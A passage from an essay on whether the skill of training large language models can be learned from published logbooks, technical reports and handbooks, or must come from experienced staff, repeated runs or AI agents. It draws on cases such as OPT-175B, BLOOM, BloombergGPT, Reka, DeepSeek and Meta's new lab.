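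A lower learning rate won't help where the best data really do change with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that larger models do best with more factual text and a smaller share of mathematics and code. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that very small models are poor predictors of performance in mathematics and programming because they haven't trained enough to do either. Well-funded teams avoid this problem by testing on medium-sized models with plenty of data, which many research institutes can't afford.

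### What to show last

The best mixture may also change during the run. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) predicts a separate mixture for each stage from how small runs progress. It got better results than RegMix while using a quarter as much compute on small models. Most developers do something simpler and save their best data for annealing.

They do this because the loss falls much faster while the learning rate is dropping than in the rest of the run. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) measured the effect on learning from a set of mathematical web pages. Placing the pages in the last 10% of training, and lowering the learning rate only then, made them about 28 times as effective as when the rate fell throughout.

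Annealing data can raise test scores substantially, at least in small models. As an experiment, Meta annealed Llama 3 models on the practice problems that come with two mathematics tests, GSM8k and MATH. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8k and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* suggests that the larger model could already reason well enough without training on these problems.

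*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) suggests instead that the data came too late in training to have much effect. Meta annealed the large model over its final 40 million tokens, and each step used 16 million, so the phase lasted about three steps. The learning rate had already fallen to 1% of its peak, so the model would hardly have changed whatever the data were. This explanation assumes that the GSM8k and MATH test was as short as the final phase, because Meta doesn't say how long the test lasted. A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the result, because the finished chat version of the model solved 96.8% of GSM8k but only 73.8% of MATH. Nobody outside Meta can tell which explanation is right. If Meta's is, a frontier team can skip this kind of data, but if Bergsma and colleagues' is, the team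 should use it earlier.

Their own experiments support placing the best data somewhat before the end of training. They trained ten 610-million-parameter models and put the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The code helped most just before the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak, which happened after 70% of the steps. When the learning rate fell more gradually, the best place was closer to the end. They can predict the best place from the learning rate and weight decay, and by their calculation OLMo 2's developers had placed their best data well. The largest model in the experiments had 3.9 billion parameters.

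Annealing is also a way to test data with little compute. Meta annealed a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, 30% of which came from the dataset under test. The OLMo 2 developers introduced a smaller version, the microanneal. A standard microanneal for Olmo 3 mixed 5 billion tokens of new data with 5 billion of web text, and the team compared the result with an anneal on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Without this comparison, the team would credit the new data with some of the benefit of annealing itself.

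The Olmo 3 team tested 25 sources of mathematics in 80 microanneals and kept five. It rejected four of the five types of AI-written text in a popular NVIDIA collection because ordinary web text did better. Promising sources then went into five rounds of full anneals on 100 billion tokens, since datasets that help separately may not help together. The team also turned some of the resulting models into chatbots to check that the gains survived. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* recommends another step that takes little compute, annealing three times on the same data in different orders and averaging the three models. The average always did at least as well as the best of the three.

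Outsiders can run such tests if someone publishes a checkpoint from before the learning rate falls. *KletterMix* (2026), a project on German training text, took such a checkpoint from Olmo 3 and annealed it five times with different shares of German. Each run used 12 billion tokens and a single server with eight GPUs.

The newest open recipes devote far more text to this phase than Olmo 3, which used 100 billion tokens after almost 6 trillion of ordinary pretraining. The Loopie models have an annealing pool of 1.26 trillion tokens, more than half as large as their first stage, and NVIDIA had already prepared all of it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes an annealing phase with about 1 trillion tokens of code and nearly as many of worked examples for chatbots and agents. That phase also included reworded practice questions from 25 standard tests.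 Meta left such material out of Llama 3 so that its test scores would reflect general ability. A difference between two models' scores can therefore reflect this choice as much as the skill of the teams.

### Judgment, secrecy and missing experiments

Much of what looks like good judgment about data has turned out to be secret or untested rather than tacit. For example, *Zamba* (2024) notes that earlier teams may have annealed on special data without saying so. After the developers of MiniCPM, a small model, described the method in detail in 2024, several others reported using it within months, so a description was enough for the knowledge to spread.

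For data mixtures, the obstacle was more often that nobody had done the experiment or that nobody had published it. Chen and colleagues answered several open questions with models that a university could afford to train. In a different case, RegMix's developers left the true size of their small models in the code but did not mention it in the paper.

The law also limits what teams use and disclose. The Olmo 3 team found several excellent public datasets that it couldn't adopt because their licences were too restrictive, so it rebuilt them with other AI models. Copyright owners have sued developers over training data, which gives a company a reason to say little about its sources even if it has no recipe to protect. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company is silent out of legal caution or commercial secrecy.

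These rebuilt datasets are also a small test of whether a written recipe is enough. In microanneals, the team's two copies of mathematics datasets did about as well as the originals. Its copy of SwallowCode, a collection of rewritten Python programs, followed the published procedure but raised the score on a programming test by only 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original. Using two and a half times as much of the copied data made up the difference, raising the gain to 13.5 points. So the recipes mostly worked for an experienced team.

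Choosing data still takes some judgment. The Olmo 3 developers kept question-and-answer data out of the main part of pretraining, partly because it raises test scores so much that it would hide the effects of everything else. They dropped a yes-or-no test because models kept switching between answering mostly yes and mostly no. Developers learn to make such decisions by being misled, though a new team can now read about them. Deciding what a model should be good at also takes judgment, but any company has to decide that about its products.

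Outsiders also lack frontier companies' records of which gains from small experiments lasted at full scale. But these records are mostly data mixtures and scores, and an employee could explain much of them to a competitor in an afternoon.

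## Logbooks, technical reports and handbooks

Some developers have written down much of what they learned from large runs. Engineers keep a logbook during the run, write a technical report after it ends, and may later collect advice from several runs in a handbook. A logbook records failed attempts and the order of events but contains little general advice. A report gives the final settings and results but usually omits most of the failures. A handbook gives general rules, often without the circumstances in which they worked.

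### The OPT-175B logbook

Meta trained OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, on 992 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. According to Lockwood, the run began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022. The on-call engineers' logbook is 114 pages long, nearly two pages a day.

Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 servers. Zhang and colleagues estimate from the difference between these two numbers that software restarted the run over 70 more times, so the run was interrupted almost twice a day.

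The loss also kept diverging, and the engineers tried other fixes besides rewinding and lowering the learning rate. Early in the run they cut the maximum size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor for small 16-bit numbers rescued the run after some divergences but not others. They also installed a newer version of Megatron partway through, which made training faster and reduced the growth of values inside the network.

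Lockwood estimates that the job was running for between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time. He divides the total computation by the cluster's speed:

4.30 × 10²³ / (992 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days

That is 54% of the 63 calendar days, or 61% of the 56 days that one engineer gave as the run's length. (Lockwood's slightly lower figures seem to assume 1,024 GPUs.) The true share was probably higher, because 147 trillion operations per second was the best speed the GPUs reached, not their average. Even so, it was far below the 90% that Meta reported for Llama 3 on 16 times as many GPUs.

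Zhang and colleagues cover these events in about a page and refer readers to the logbook for details. The page is enough to warn others against using plain gradient descent, but with the logbook readers can also see what else the engineers had changed around the same time and judge for themselves whether the optimizer was to blame. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) explains that Meta released the logbook so that other researchers could build on the work, and to disclose "the human overhead required" when a run becomes unstable. In a later post, Meta AI said it hoped the notes would help newcomers to the field.

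### BLOOM's chronicles and Marin's open notes

BigScience, a research workshop that Hugging Face launched, invited anyone to follow BLOOM's loss curves online during the training run, which started on 11 March 2022 on 416 GPUs of a French public supercomputer (BigScience, 2022). For an earlier model, BigScience had copied the raw log to a public website every hour.

BLOOM's training run was fairly calm, with one or two GPU failures a week (*BLOOM*, 2022). Spare servers took over automatically, and the team saved a checkpoint every three hours. Hardware failures interrupted the training of Meta's OPT-175B roughly three to five times as often per GPU, although the two teams counted failures differently. Someone who had read only BLOOM's chronicles would have planned for far too few repairs on Meta's cluster.

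BLOOM's training went smoothly partly because BigScience had already struggled with a trial model of 104 billion parameters. BigScience kept separate chronicles of those attempts, and *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) reproduces some of the loss curves from the failed ones. An account of the final run alone would have made training at this scale look much easier than it was.

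Marin goes further and publishes its engineers' notes while they are still working on a problem. Its 32-billion-parameter model didn't fully recover from one spike, and in the notes on that spike an engineer writes "I dunno why". The notes also list the remedies that failed. Working in public let outsiders give advice while it could still affect the run.

### What technical reports leave out

Among the companies with very large models, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot have published some of the most useful reports. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives rough data proportions and a table of what broke, but not the length of the annealing test that failed to improve the largest model. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 has the full formula for QK-Clip, though the comparisons with and without it use only smaller models. DeepSeek describes how it stabilised DeepSeek-V4 but can't fully explain why the measures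 worked. Other teams can copy these remedies, but they learn much less about what the engineers tried first.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less about how they train their best models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report omitted the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety.

Teams also leave out material that nobody wants to hide, because once they know the answer, the wrong turns look like a waste of the reader's time. Most of the decisions that mattered never make it into the final paper, according to the abstract of *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, a lecture by Lewis Tunstall, who worked on SmolLM3 at Hugging Face.

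A report can also be wrong about what happened, because it describes what its authors believe they did. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on two open models called Metis-1.6, includes an audit of the author's training code. The settings named an optimizer called AdaMuon, but the program never started it, and a mismatch in the code meant that AdamW, the common version of Adam, trained every attention matrix. Without the audit, readers might have copied a method that the training never used. The author also found that one model had learned to ignore a memory table with 1.77 billion parameters. Deleting the table changed the loss by less than 0.001.

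### Handbooks

Hugging Face has written two of the best-known handbooks. One, the Ultra-Scale Playbook, explains how to divide a model among many GPUs. It is nearly 100 pages long and draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. This subject suits a handbook because a reader can calculate how much memory each arrangement needs and measure its speed within minutes.

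The Smol Training Playbook (2025) is closer to an edited logbook. Besides the seed bug that made the team restart SmolLM3, it describes a sudden loss of speed within hours of the launch. The full 24-terabyte dataset had overloaded the shared storage, which began moving files out while the GPUs still needed them. The engineers copied the data onto each server, but the speed kept dropping. They then reproduced the problem on any single server they chose, which ruled out broken hardware. The drops became smaller when they planned a shorter run. The program that fed data to the GPUs was building an index that grew with the number of steps, so the short trial runs had never exposed the fault.

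A reader can now check for this fault before launching. However, the playbook's example swaps the headings for the short-run and long-run settings. An experienced reader will notice the error at once, but a beginner may not.

Stas Bekman worked full time on training BLOOM and IDEFICS-80B, a model for images and text, as he recounts in *Machine Learning Engineering Open Book* (2023). His handbook covers networks, storage, debugging and instability, and also refers readers to the logbooks. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists six public ones, the latest from 2023, and describes them as among the best sources on instabilities and choosing settings.

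Sam Foreman, whose group trains models at Argonne, is credited alongside Bekman in one edition of the handbook and now teaches the subject. His course, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), uses his group's runs, including the failures, and separates the lessons he expects to hold elsewhere from those that depend on the machine. Its summary of BLOOM goes wrong in attributing "frequent loss spikes" to the run. Bekman's handbook describes the run as free of stability problems, and Bloomberg's engineers, who had studied it, mention a single spike that went away by itself.

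### What a reader needs to apply one rule

Part of the handbook is a rule for the size of a model's random starting weights. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, recommend drawing them with a standard deviation of

√(1 / (3n))

where n is the model's width. BLOOM has a width of 14,336, which gives 0.0048. Megatron-LM's default was 0.02, about four times as large. With the default, BigScience's 104-billion-parameter trials couldn't get past the first few thousand steps. Working backwards, 0.02 is right for a width of about 830, so the default suited only a much smaller model. BigScience found the formula in the report on the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG.

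The rule fits on one line, but using it requires knowing several other things. The width is the number of values that pass from layer to layer, not the size of the larger block inside each layer. In BLOOM's design that block is four times as wide, so confusing the two would make the starting weights half as large as they should be. Some weights also need a smaller starting size. Bloomberg divided the usual starting size by √(2L) for two sets of weights in each layer, where L is the number of layers. With 70 layers, this makes them about 12 times smaller. The reader has to check whether the training software already makes this correction, or it may be applied twice or not at all.

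The rule for the spread of the starting weights also doesn't cover random seeds, which need to differ between GPUs. SmolLM3's weights could therefore have had exactly the right spread and still been wrong. A team using muP needs a different rule for the output layer. If a run stalls, somebody has to work out whether the starting weights are responsible before changing them. Bekman and Foreman think the rule was crucial to BLOOM's stability but surely not the only reason for it.

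An experienced engineer would hardly notice needing this knowledge. All of it can be written down, and most of it has been, but in different places.

### What readers managed to train

Bloomberg, the financial information company, provides the best evidence of how much a team can achieve by reading. It trained a 50-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. *BloombergGPT* (2023) calls the OPT chronicles and the BLOOM team's experiences "crucial enablers". The engineers also used BLOOM's architecture and the formula for starting weights.

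The engineers still needed several attempts. In the first, they fed the model its financial documents in date order, so that newer facts would replace older ones. After a week the model had almost stopped improving. They couldn't tell whether it would improve again once the documents became more recent, so they shuffled the data and started again.

The second attempt learned much faster, but after about four and a half days the gradients began to grow. The team tried four variations, with lower learning rates, more precise arithmetic in the last layer, or a cut in the maximum gradient from 1.0 to 0.3. The same cut had helped OPT-175B, but it didn't solve Bloomberg's problem. The engineers then plotted the size of the weights in every component, and a normalisation step at the start of the first layer stood out. They could learn from the published logbooks that growing gradients were dangerous,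 but they had to find the source in their own model.

The successful run took about 53 days. Near the end, the loss on held-out text stopped falling, and the team lowered the learning rate three times before giving up on further progress. The finished model averaged 62.5% on five public financial tests, compared with 54.4% for BLOOM, which used more than twice as much compute. Bloomberg's private collection of financial text explains much of that lead, so the lead is weak evidence of training skill. But the team completed a large model, and its mistakes apparently delayed it by weeks rather than years.

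Bloomberg also used a proprietary Amazon library to divide the model among GPUs. Its report thanks one person at NVIDIA and one at Amazon, who was the lead author of the paper on that library. The report doesn't explain what either person did, so their help may have been essential or merely convenient.

Foreman's group at Argonne is another case. His course draws on the OPT logbook and Meta's failure figures. The group has finished two runs with 2-billion-parameter models, one of them on 7.8 trillion tokens. Its 20-billion-parameter runs were still going in August 2026, and its 80-billion-parameter run had failed within 14 steps.

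At much smaller scale, people can clearly learn to train a model by reading. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32h*, Thomas (2026) describes training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 with code based on a book by Sebastian Raschka. He did his first run on a single graphics card at home.

Reports can also help with much larger runs if the reader already has experience. Hugging Face notes that Moonshot started from DeepSeek-V3's architecture when it designed Kimi K2. By the 6ND rule, Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 17 times as much as Bloomberg's model. But Moonshot had trained large models before, and it still had to invent QK-Clip.

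These cases leave out teams that read the same texts and failed. Those teams have little reason to publish, so nobody knows what share of readers succeed.

### Advice that fails at a larger scale

Foreman teaches a sensible test for choosing the learning rate, but it failed on Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model. The team raises the rate during a brief run, finds the point at which the loss shoots up, and picks a rate safely below it. Every rate chosen this way for the 80-billion-parameter model produced invalid numbers within about a dozen steps. The optimizer mano had looked safest in the test but failed first, at step 5. The attempt with another optimizer, SophiaG, used about 6,100 server-hours before it failed.

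Foreman now blames the limited precision of BF16 in such a wide model rather than the learning rate. He recommends a longer warm-up and a limit on the gradient. His group had found a stable configuration by August but hadn't yet completed a run with it, so the diagnosis may change. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, another common rule, made the same model fail at step 7 instead of step 29.

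Saving checkpoints in the background is standard advice, and it cut the pause for a 20-billion-parameter model from 23.6 seconds to 5.4. But on more than 512 servers, the saved data competed with the gradients for the same network and crashed the whole job. The group had to limit how many processes could write at once. Someone who had tested background saving only on a small cluster would have had no reason to expect the crash.

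Advice can also fail because it is applied to a different model. The SmolLM3 team followed a published recommendation to make code 25% of the training text, but scores on English tests dropped significantly, so the team cut the share to 10%.

Handbooks also go out of date because the software changes. Argonne's group merged changes from the main version of TorchTitan 46 times in seven weeks, and it runs a 50-step test after each merge because any merge could alter the results. Instructions for one version may be wrong a month later, much as the textbook of weapons design would have been.

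### Is the rest hard to write, or do companies gain by silence?

Developers who want to be understood provide the fairest test of whether the knowledge is hard to write down. BigScience, Marin and Hugging Face had good reason to explain what they knew, and Hugging Face says it started BigScience because it feared the knowledge would stay in a few companies. But secrecy can't explain why Bloomberg ran into trouble despite having BigScience's chronicles, or why Hugging Face's own code for tensor parallelism, a subject its handbook covers, had a fault.

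But the missing knowledge turned out to be easy to state. The seed bug and the growing index can each be described in a sentence, and nobody had written them down because nobody had found them yet. The texts are less helpful for recognising which of their warnings applies to a new problem. Bloomberg's engineers seem to have learned that by trying remedies that didn't work. Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" for this reason.

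At the frontier, companies' decisions to withhold information explain most of the gap better than tacit know-how does. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and main settings in 2020, and Meta used them for OPT-175B. In 2023, OpenAI withheld the same kind of information about GPT-4. A model's parameter count was still easy to write down, but it had become more valuable to competitors.

The public record is therefore less detailed for the largest runs, where detail would be most useful. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as BLOOM but only a thirtieth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta published statistics and a report for the Llama run, but nothing like the day-by-day logbook it had released for OPT-175B. A newcomer can read in detail how engineers rescued a run of BLOOM's size, but a team attempting one a hundred times larger has to rely mostly on its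 own tests or on people who have done it before.

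## How teams acquire the skill through people and practice

If part of the know-how is tacit, it should spread the way knowledge of how to build the TEA laser did, through contact with people who have already succeeded and through repeated attempts. A new team with veterans of earlier large runs should do much better than one without, which should need several runs to catch up.

The success of teams with veterans is weak evidence by itself that skill is the limit, because engineers who change employers bring secrets as well as skill. Improvement over repeated runs is better evidence, since a team can use a secret as soon as it hears it but needs practice to acquire a skill. However, repeated runs may also help a team rediscover what others kept secret.

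### Founders who had done it before

Several well-known AI developers were founded by people who had worked on earlier large training runs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on its scaling laws. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded the French company Mistral after Mensch had worked on DeepMind's Chinchilla model and the other two on Meta's first Llama. According to Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, Yi Tay co-led Google's PaLM 2. He later co-founded the start-up Reka.

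| Team | Earlier experience | First competitive model | Time from founding | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Claude, March 2023 | about two years | undisclosed |
| Mistral | DeepMind, Meta | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | about five months | undisclosed |
| Reka | Google, among others | Reka Flash, 21 billion parameters | under a year | rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips |
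| DeepSeek | a hedge fund's own cluster | DeepSeek 67B, January 2024 | under a year | about 8 × 10²³ FLOP for the run |
| Meta's new lab | OpenAI, Google, Apple, Anthropic | Muse Spark, April 2026 | about ten months | undisclosed |

These times are only loosely comparable. Anthropic had a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but delayed its release. Mistral 7B was a small model that beat larger open ones, and Reka matched GPT-3.5, which was already more than a year old. Still, DeepSeek had few known veterans and was about as fast as the teams that had them.

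### What Yi Tay brought from Google and what he lost

Tay's 2024 essay *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* describes which parts of a veteran's experience transfer to a new company and which don't. Tay's startup, Reka, couldn't afford to train a series of increasingly large trial models, as a large developer would. The team changed many things at once, relied on instinct, and found its recipes for models with 7 and 21 billion parameters after only a few small trial runs.

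Tay says this was because he and his colleagues already had a good idea of what would work. Suppose a team faces eight design choices with two options each, which makes 256 combinations. If its members already know the right option for six of the choices, only four combinations are left to test. An inexperienced team could reach the same answer but would need more compute.

This is Tay's own account of his success, and he admits to some luck. Start-ups that relied on instinct and failed are less likely to publish essays about it. Tay also warns that differences in data and infrastructure can change the outcome even for people who have trained very good models before.

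Much of what Tay had relied on stayed at Google. Reka rented clusters from several providers, and some failed every few hours because of bad cables or GPUs. On others, saving a checkpoint took so long that it timed out. One cluster could be much worse than another from the same provider, and Reka had almost no way to tell in advance. The team had to write its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and install its own file system. Tay, who had used Google's TPU chips for all his large models, also had to learn the tools that programmers commonly use outside Google.

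At Google, he had once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and the run never failed. He later couldn't tell whether TPUs were more reliable than GPUs or whether Google's hardware team had handled failures without his noticing. So a veteran may not know how much of a successful run depended on other people's work, and a company that hires one may not find out until its own cluster breaks.

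Tay brought his judgment about models to Reka, but the ability to keep a cluster running depended on Google's staff and software. Reka rebuilt enough of that ability to match GPT-3.5 within a year, so lacking it at first hurt Reka but was not decisive at that scale. Tay returned to Google after a year and a half, and in *Returning to Google DeepMind* he lists PyTorch, GPUs and outside infrastructure among the things he had learned.

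### DeepSeek's sequence of runs

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had already built a cluster of about 10,000 NVIDIA A100 chips. It therefore had experience running GPUs at scale before it trained its first large language model, which largely followed the published design of Meta's Llama.

| Model | Paper | Parameters (active per token) | Training tokens | Compute by the 6ND rule |
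|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | January 2024 | 67 billion (all) | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion (21 billion) | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

DeepSeek's training compute grew twelvefold over the four models, but never much more than threefold in one step. In V2, DeepSeek introduced compressed attention and used a mixture-of-experts design it had already tried in a 16-billion-parameter model. It reused both in V3. Between V2 and V3, it trained a programming model by continuing from a V2 checkpoint for another 6 trillion tokens. This took about three quarters as much compute as training V2 and gave the team another large run to learn from.

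DeepSeek reports that V3's training had no rollbacks and no irrecoverable loss spikes. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 330 trillion useful operations per chip per second, the same as Meta's rate for Llama 3.1 405B. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections, which NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast, so the two figures don't measure skill alone.

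This sequence fits the idea that a team learns by repetition. But DeepSeek's V4 training was notably unstable, even though the company had just trained V3 smoothly. DeepSeek had switched to the Muon optimizer and enlarged the model, so practice seems to have helped most with the parts of the design that stayed the same.

### Who DeepSeek's researchers are

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the 223 people named in DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex, a public research database, had profiles for 211 of them and known affiliations for 201. Of those 201, 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with a US institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

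An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers 356 people and seven papers, including the one on V4. The share of people with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271 (53.5%).

The database probably gives some researchers the affiliations of others with the same name. The US affiliations include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Zegart and Johnston also describe DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which doesn't match published accounts of his career. Such mistakes would mostly add foreign affiliations, so the true share of researchers with purely Chinese careers may be higher. The sample also includes people who labelled data or worked on business and compliance, about a quarter of the V3 authors.

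The bigger problem is that the study measures where people worked, not whether they had taken part in a large run. Someone whose whole career was in China could have trained large models at Alibaba or worked on GLM-130B at Tsinghua University, while a year at an American university usually involves no large runs. The study is good evidence that a team can reach DeepSeek's level without many people from American AI companies, but weak evidence that it can do so without people who have worked on large runs before.

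Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than reporters had suggested. The 31 people named on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people named on OpenAI's o1 report. Citations measure published research, though, and a widely cited researcher may never have fixed a failing training run.

Repeated runs probably gave DeepSeek some of the experience that veterans would have brought. It began with a public design at a scale others had already passed, and enlarged its models in steps. It also kept many of the same people. According to the Hoover Institution, 31 authors appear on all seven papers, from January 2024 to April 2026. Papers can credit people who have since left, but a stable group would have had time to develop routines that new hires could learn. A company that wanted to start at the frontier would have had no such runs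 to learn from, so veterans would have been more valuable to it.

### Meta's recruits

Meta already had money, processors and years of practice when it went looking for experienced people in 2025. Its Llama models had fallen behind the rest of the industry, according to AFP in ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). In June 2025 it created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Wang published a list of 11 recruits, seven of whom had worked at OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025).

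Most of the reported pay figures come from unnamed sources. Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's AI models team, reportedly received a package from Meta worth more than $200 million over several years. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (2026) says the pay depended on meeting milestones. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) lists other packages, including $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. It also mentions an offer of up to $1.5 billion to Andrew Tulloch, a figure Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous". Much of the pay was in shares, so its value depended on Meta's stock price.

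Such sums can be rational if skill is the scarce input. A cluster of 100,000 H100s cost about $5 billion in 2024, so $200 million would buy 4% more processors. An engineer who raised the cluster's useful compute by more than 4% would add more than those processors. But Deitke came from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI rather than a frontier developer, so Meta can't have been paying only for experience of frontier runs.

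The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives it a score of 52 on an index that combines several tests, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two updates followed within four months. OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* reports that, on a later version of the index, the original model scored 43 and the updates scored 51 and 54. Updates released so close together may depend more on the training that follows pretraining than on new pretraining runs.

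Meta released a much larger model, Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026, and three days later published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Digital Trends' *Meta goes toe-to-toe with the big boys* reports that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Muse Wonder Full on the index. That ranking is out of date, since Artificial Analysis (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on a newer version of the index on 28 October. Even so, Meta went from well behind the leaders to roughly level with them in about 16 months.

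Meta spent nine months rebuilding its training software, model design and data, and claims that Muse Spark needed less than a tenth of the compute to match Llama 4 Maverick (Fortune, 2026). Maverick is an easy baseline because it was a year old and widely considered disappointing, and outsiders cannot check the calculation. Meta also plans to test each generation of models before training a larger one, so even a lab with many experienced staff expects to need repeated runs.

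### Whether one person can carry the skill

Pang oversaw the new lab's infrastructure but left for OpenAI in February 2026, after seven months. He reportedly told colleagues before leaving that the infrastructure was in good shape. The lab released its model, Muse Spark, less than two months after he left, so whatever he contributed no longer depended on his being there. Perhaps his knowledge was by then in the software and the team's habits, or perhaps others had done most of the work. Either way, OpenAI may not have gained everything Meta had paid for.

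Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch, who had joined Meta after all, delayed his departure until the company had launched its Muse models and assistant. This suggests that he or Meta thought his presence still mattered before the launch.

One person can bring a particular fix or a sense of which settings to try. Tay's experience suggests that the ability to run a cluster is harder to transfer, because it depends on many people and on software that even an experienced hire may never have seen. A group from one company could bring more of its routines, but Meta hired from several companies, and its recruits had to develop new routines together. Amy Anton, who recruited for DeepMind and now works for an investment firm, warned at the time that a company needs cohesion and not just "a trophy case of researchers".

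Staff also move so often that few companies can keep a skill to themselves for long. Luke Metz left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

### Do good researchers make the models, or follow the processors?

Staff moves prove little if good researchers go where the money and compute are. A company that buys more chips would then attract better people and also train better models, even if those people added nothing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made part of this argument when he said having the most compute per researcher helps in "attracting the best people".

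High pay doesn't settle the matter either. Anton points out that a famous recruit attracts others, so part of the pay is for publicity. The economist Avi Goldfarb calculates that someone who raised Meta's profits by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million, since its profit in 2024 was $62.4 billion. But he says nobody yet knows whether such people are overpaid or underpaid.

Access to compute explains the start-ups less well. The founders of Anthropic, Mistral and Reka left companies with far more processors than they could buy at first, and still trained good models quickly. Their reputations helped them raise money for chips, though, so skill and compute weren't independent even here. Meta had plenty of processors while Llama was falling behind, which also suggests that compute isn't enough. But after June 2025 it changed its staff, software and management while buying more hardware, so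 outsiders can't tell how much of its recovery was due to the new recruits.

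## Whether AI systems can supply the skill

A company that can't hire people experienced in large training runs might get their skill from an AI system instead. If so, its team could rely on a language model to diagnose faults, tune settings and watch the run, and would waste little more compute than a team that has trained large models before. Parts of this claim can be tested, because developers now use language models as agents, which run programs, read the results and choose the next step. There is most evidence on whether agents can write training code, less on whether they can run experiments, and least on whether they can decide what to do about a large run in progress.

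### Writing training code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test the company runs on each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

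These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company warns that 52 is not the speed-up to expect in real training, because the result depends on how slow the starting code was. Production code has much less room for improvement. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Meta's chips averaged about 330 trillion while training Llama 3.1 405B. Even perfect code could have made that run only about three times as fast with the same arithmetic. The comparison between models is more informative, because their results went from slightly below a skilled person's to far above it in under a year.

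Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Singularity-Bench*, tested something closer to pretraining. They gave 11 agents a basic training program, 8 million web documents and four NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, with no internet access. Each agent had 12 hours to design and train a language model from scratch. For comparison, the researchers used the published OLMo 2 recipe to train a model for 12 hours on the same hardware.

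On held-out documents, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 12.77 and the human recipe reached 14.17, or losses of about 2.55 and 2.65. If loss falls with compute as C^(−0.05), the rate assumed above for silent errors, the human recipe would need about 2.2 times the compute to match Claude's loss. Three other agents also beat the human recipe, including one that used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download.

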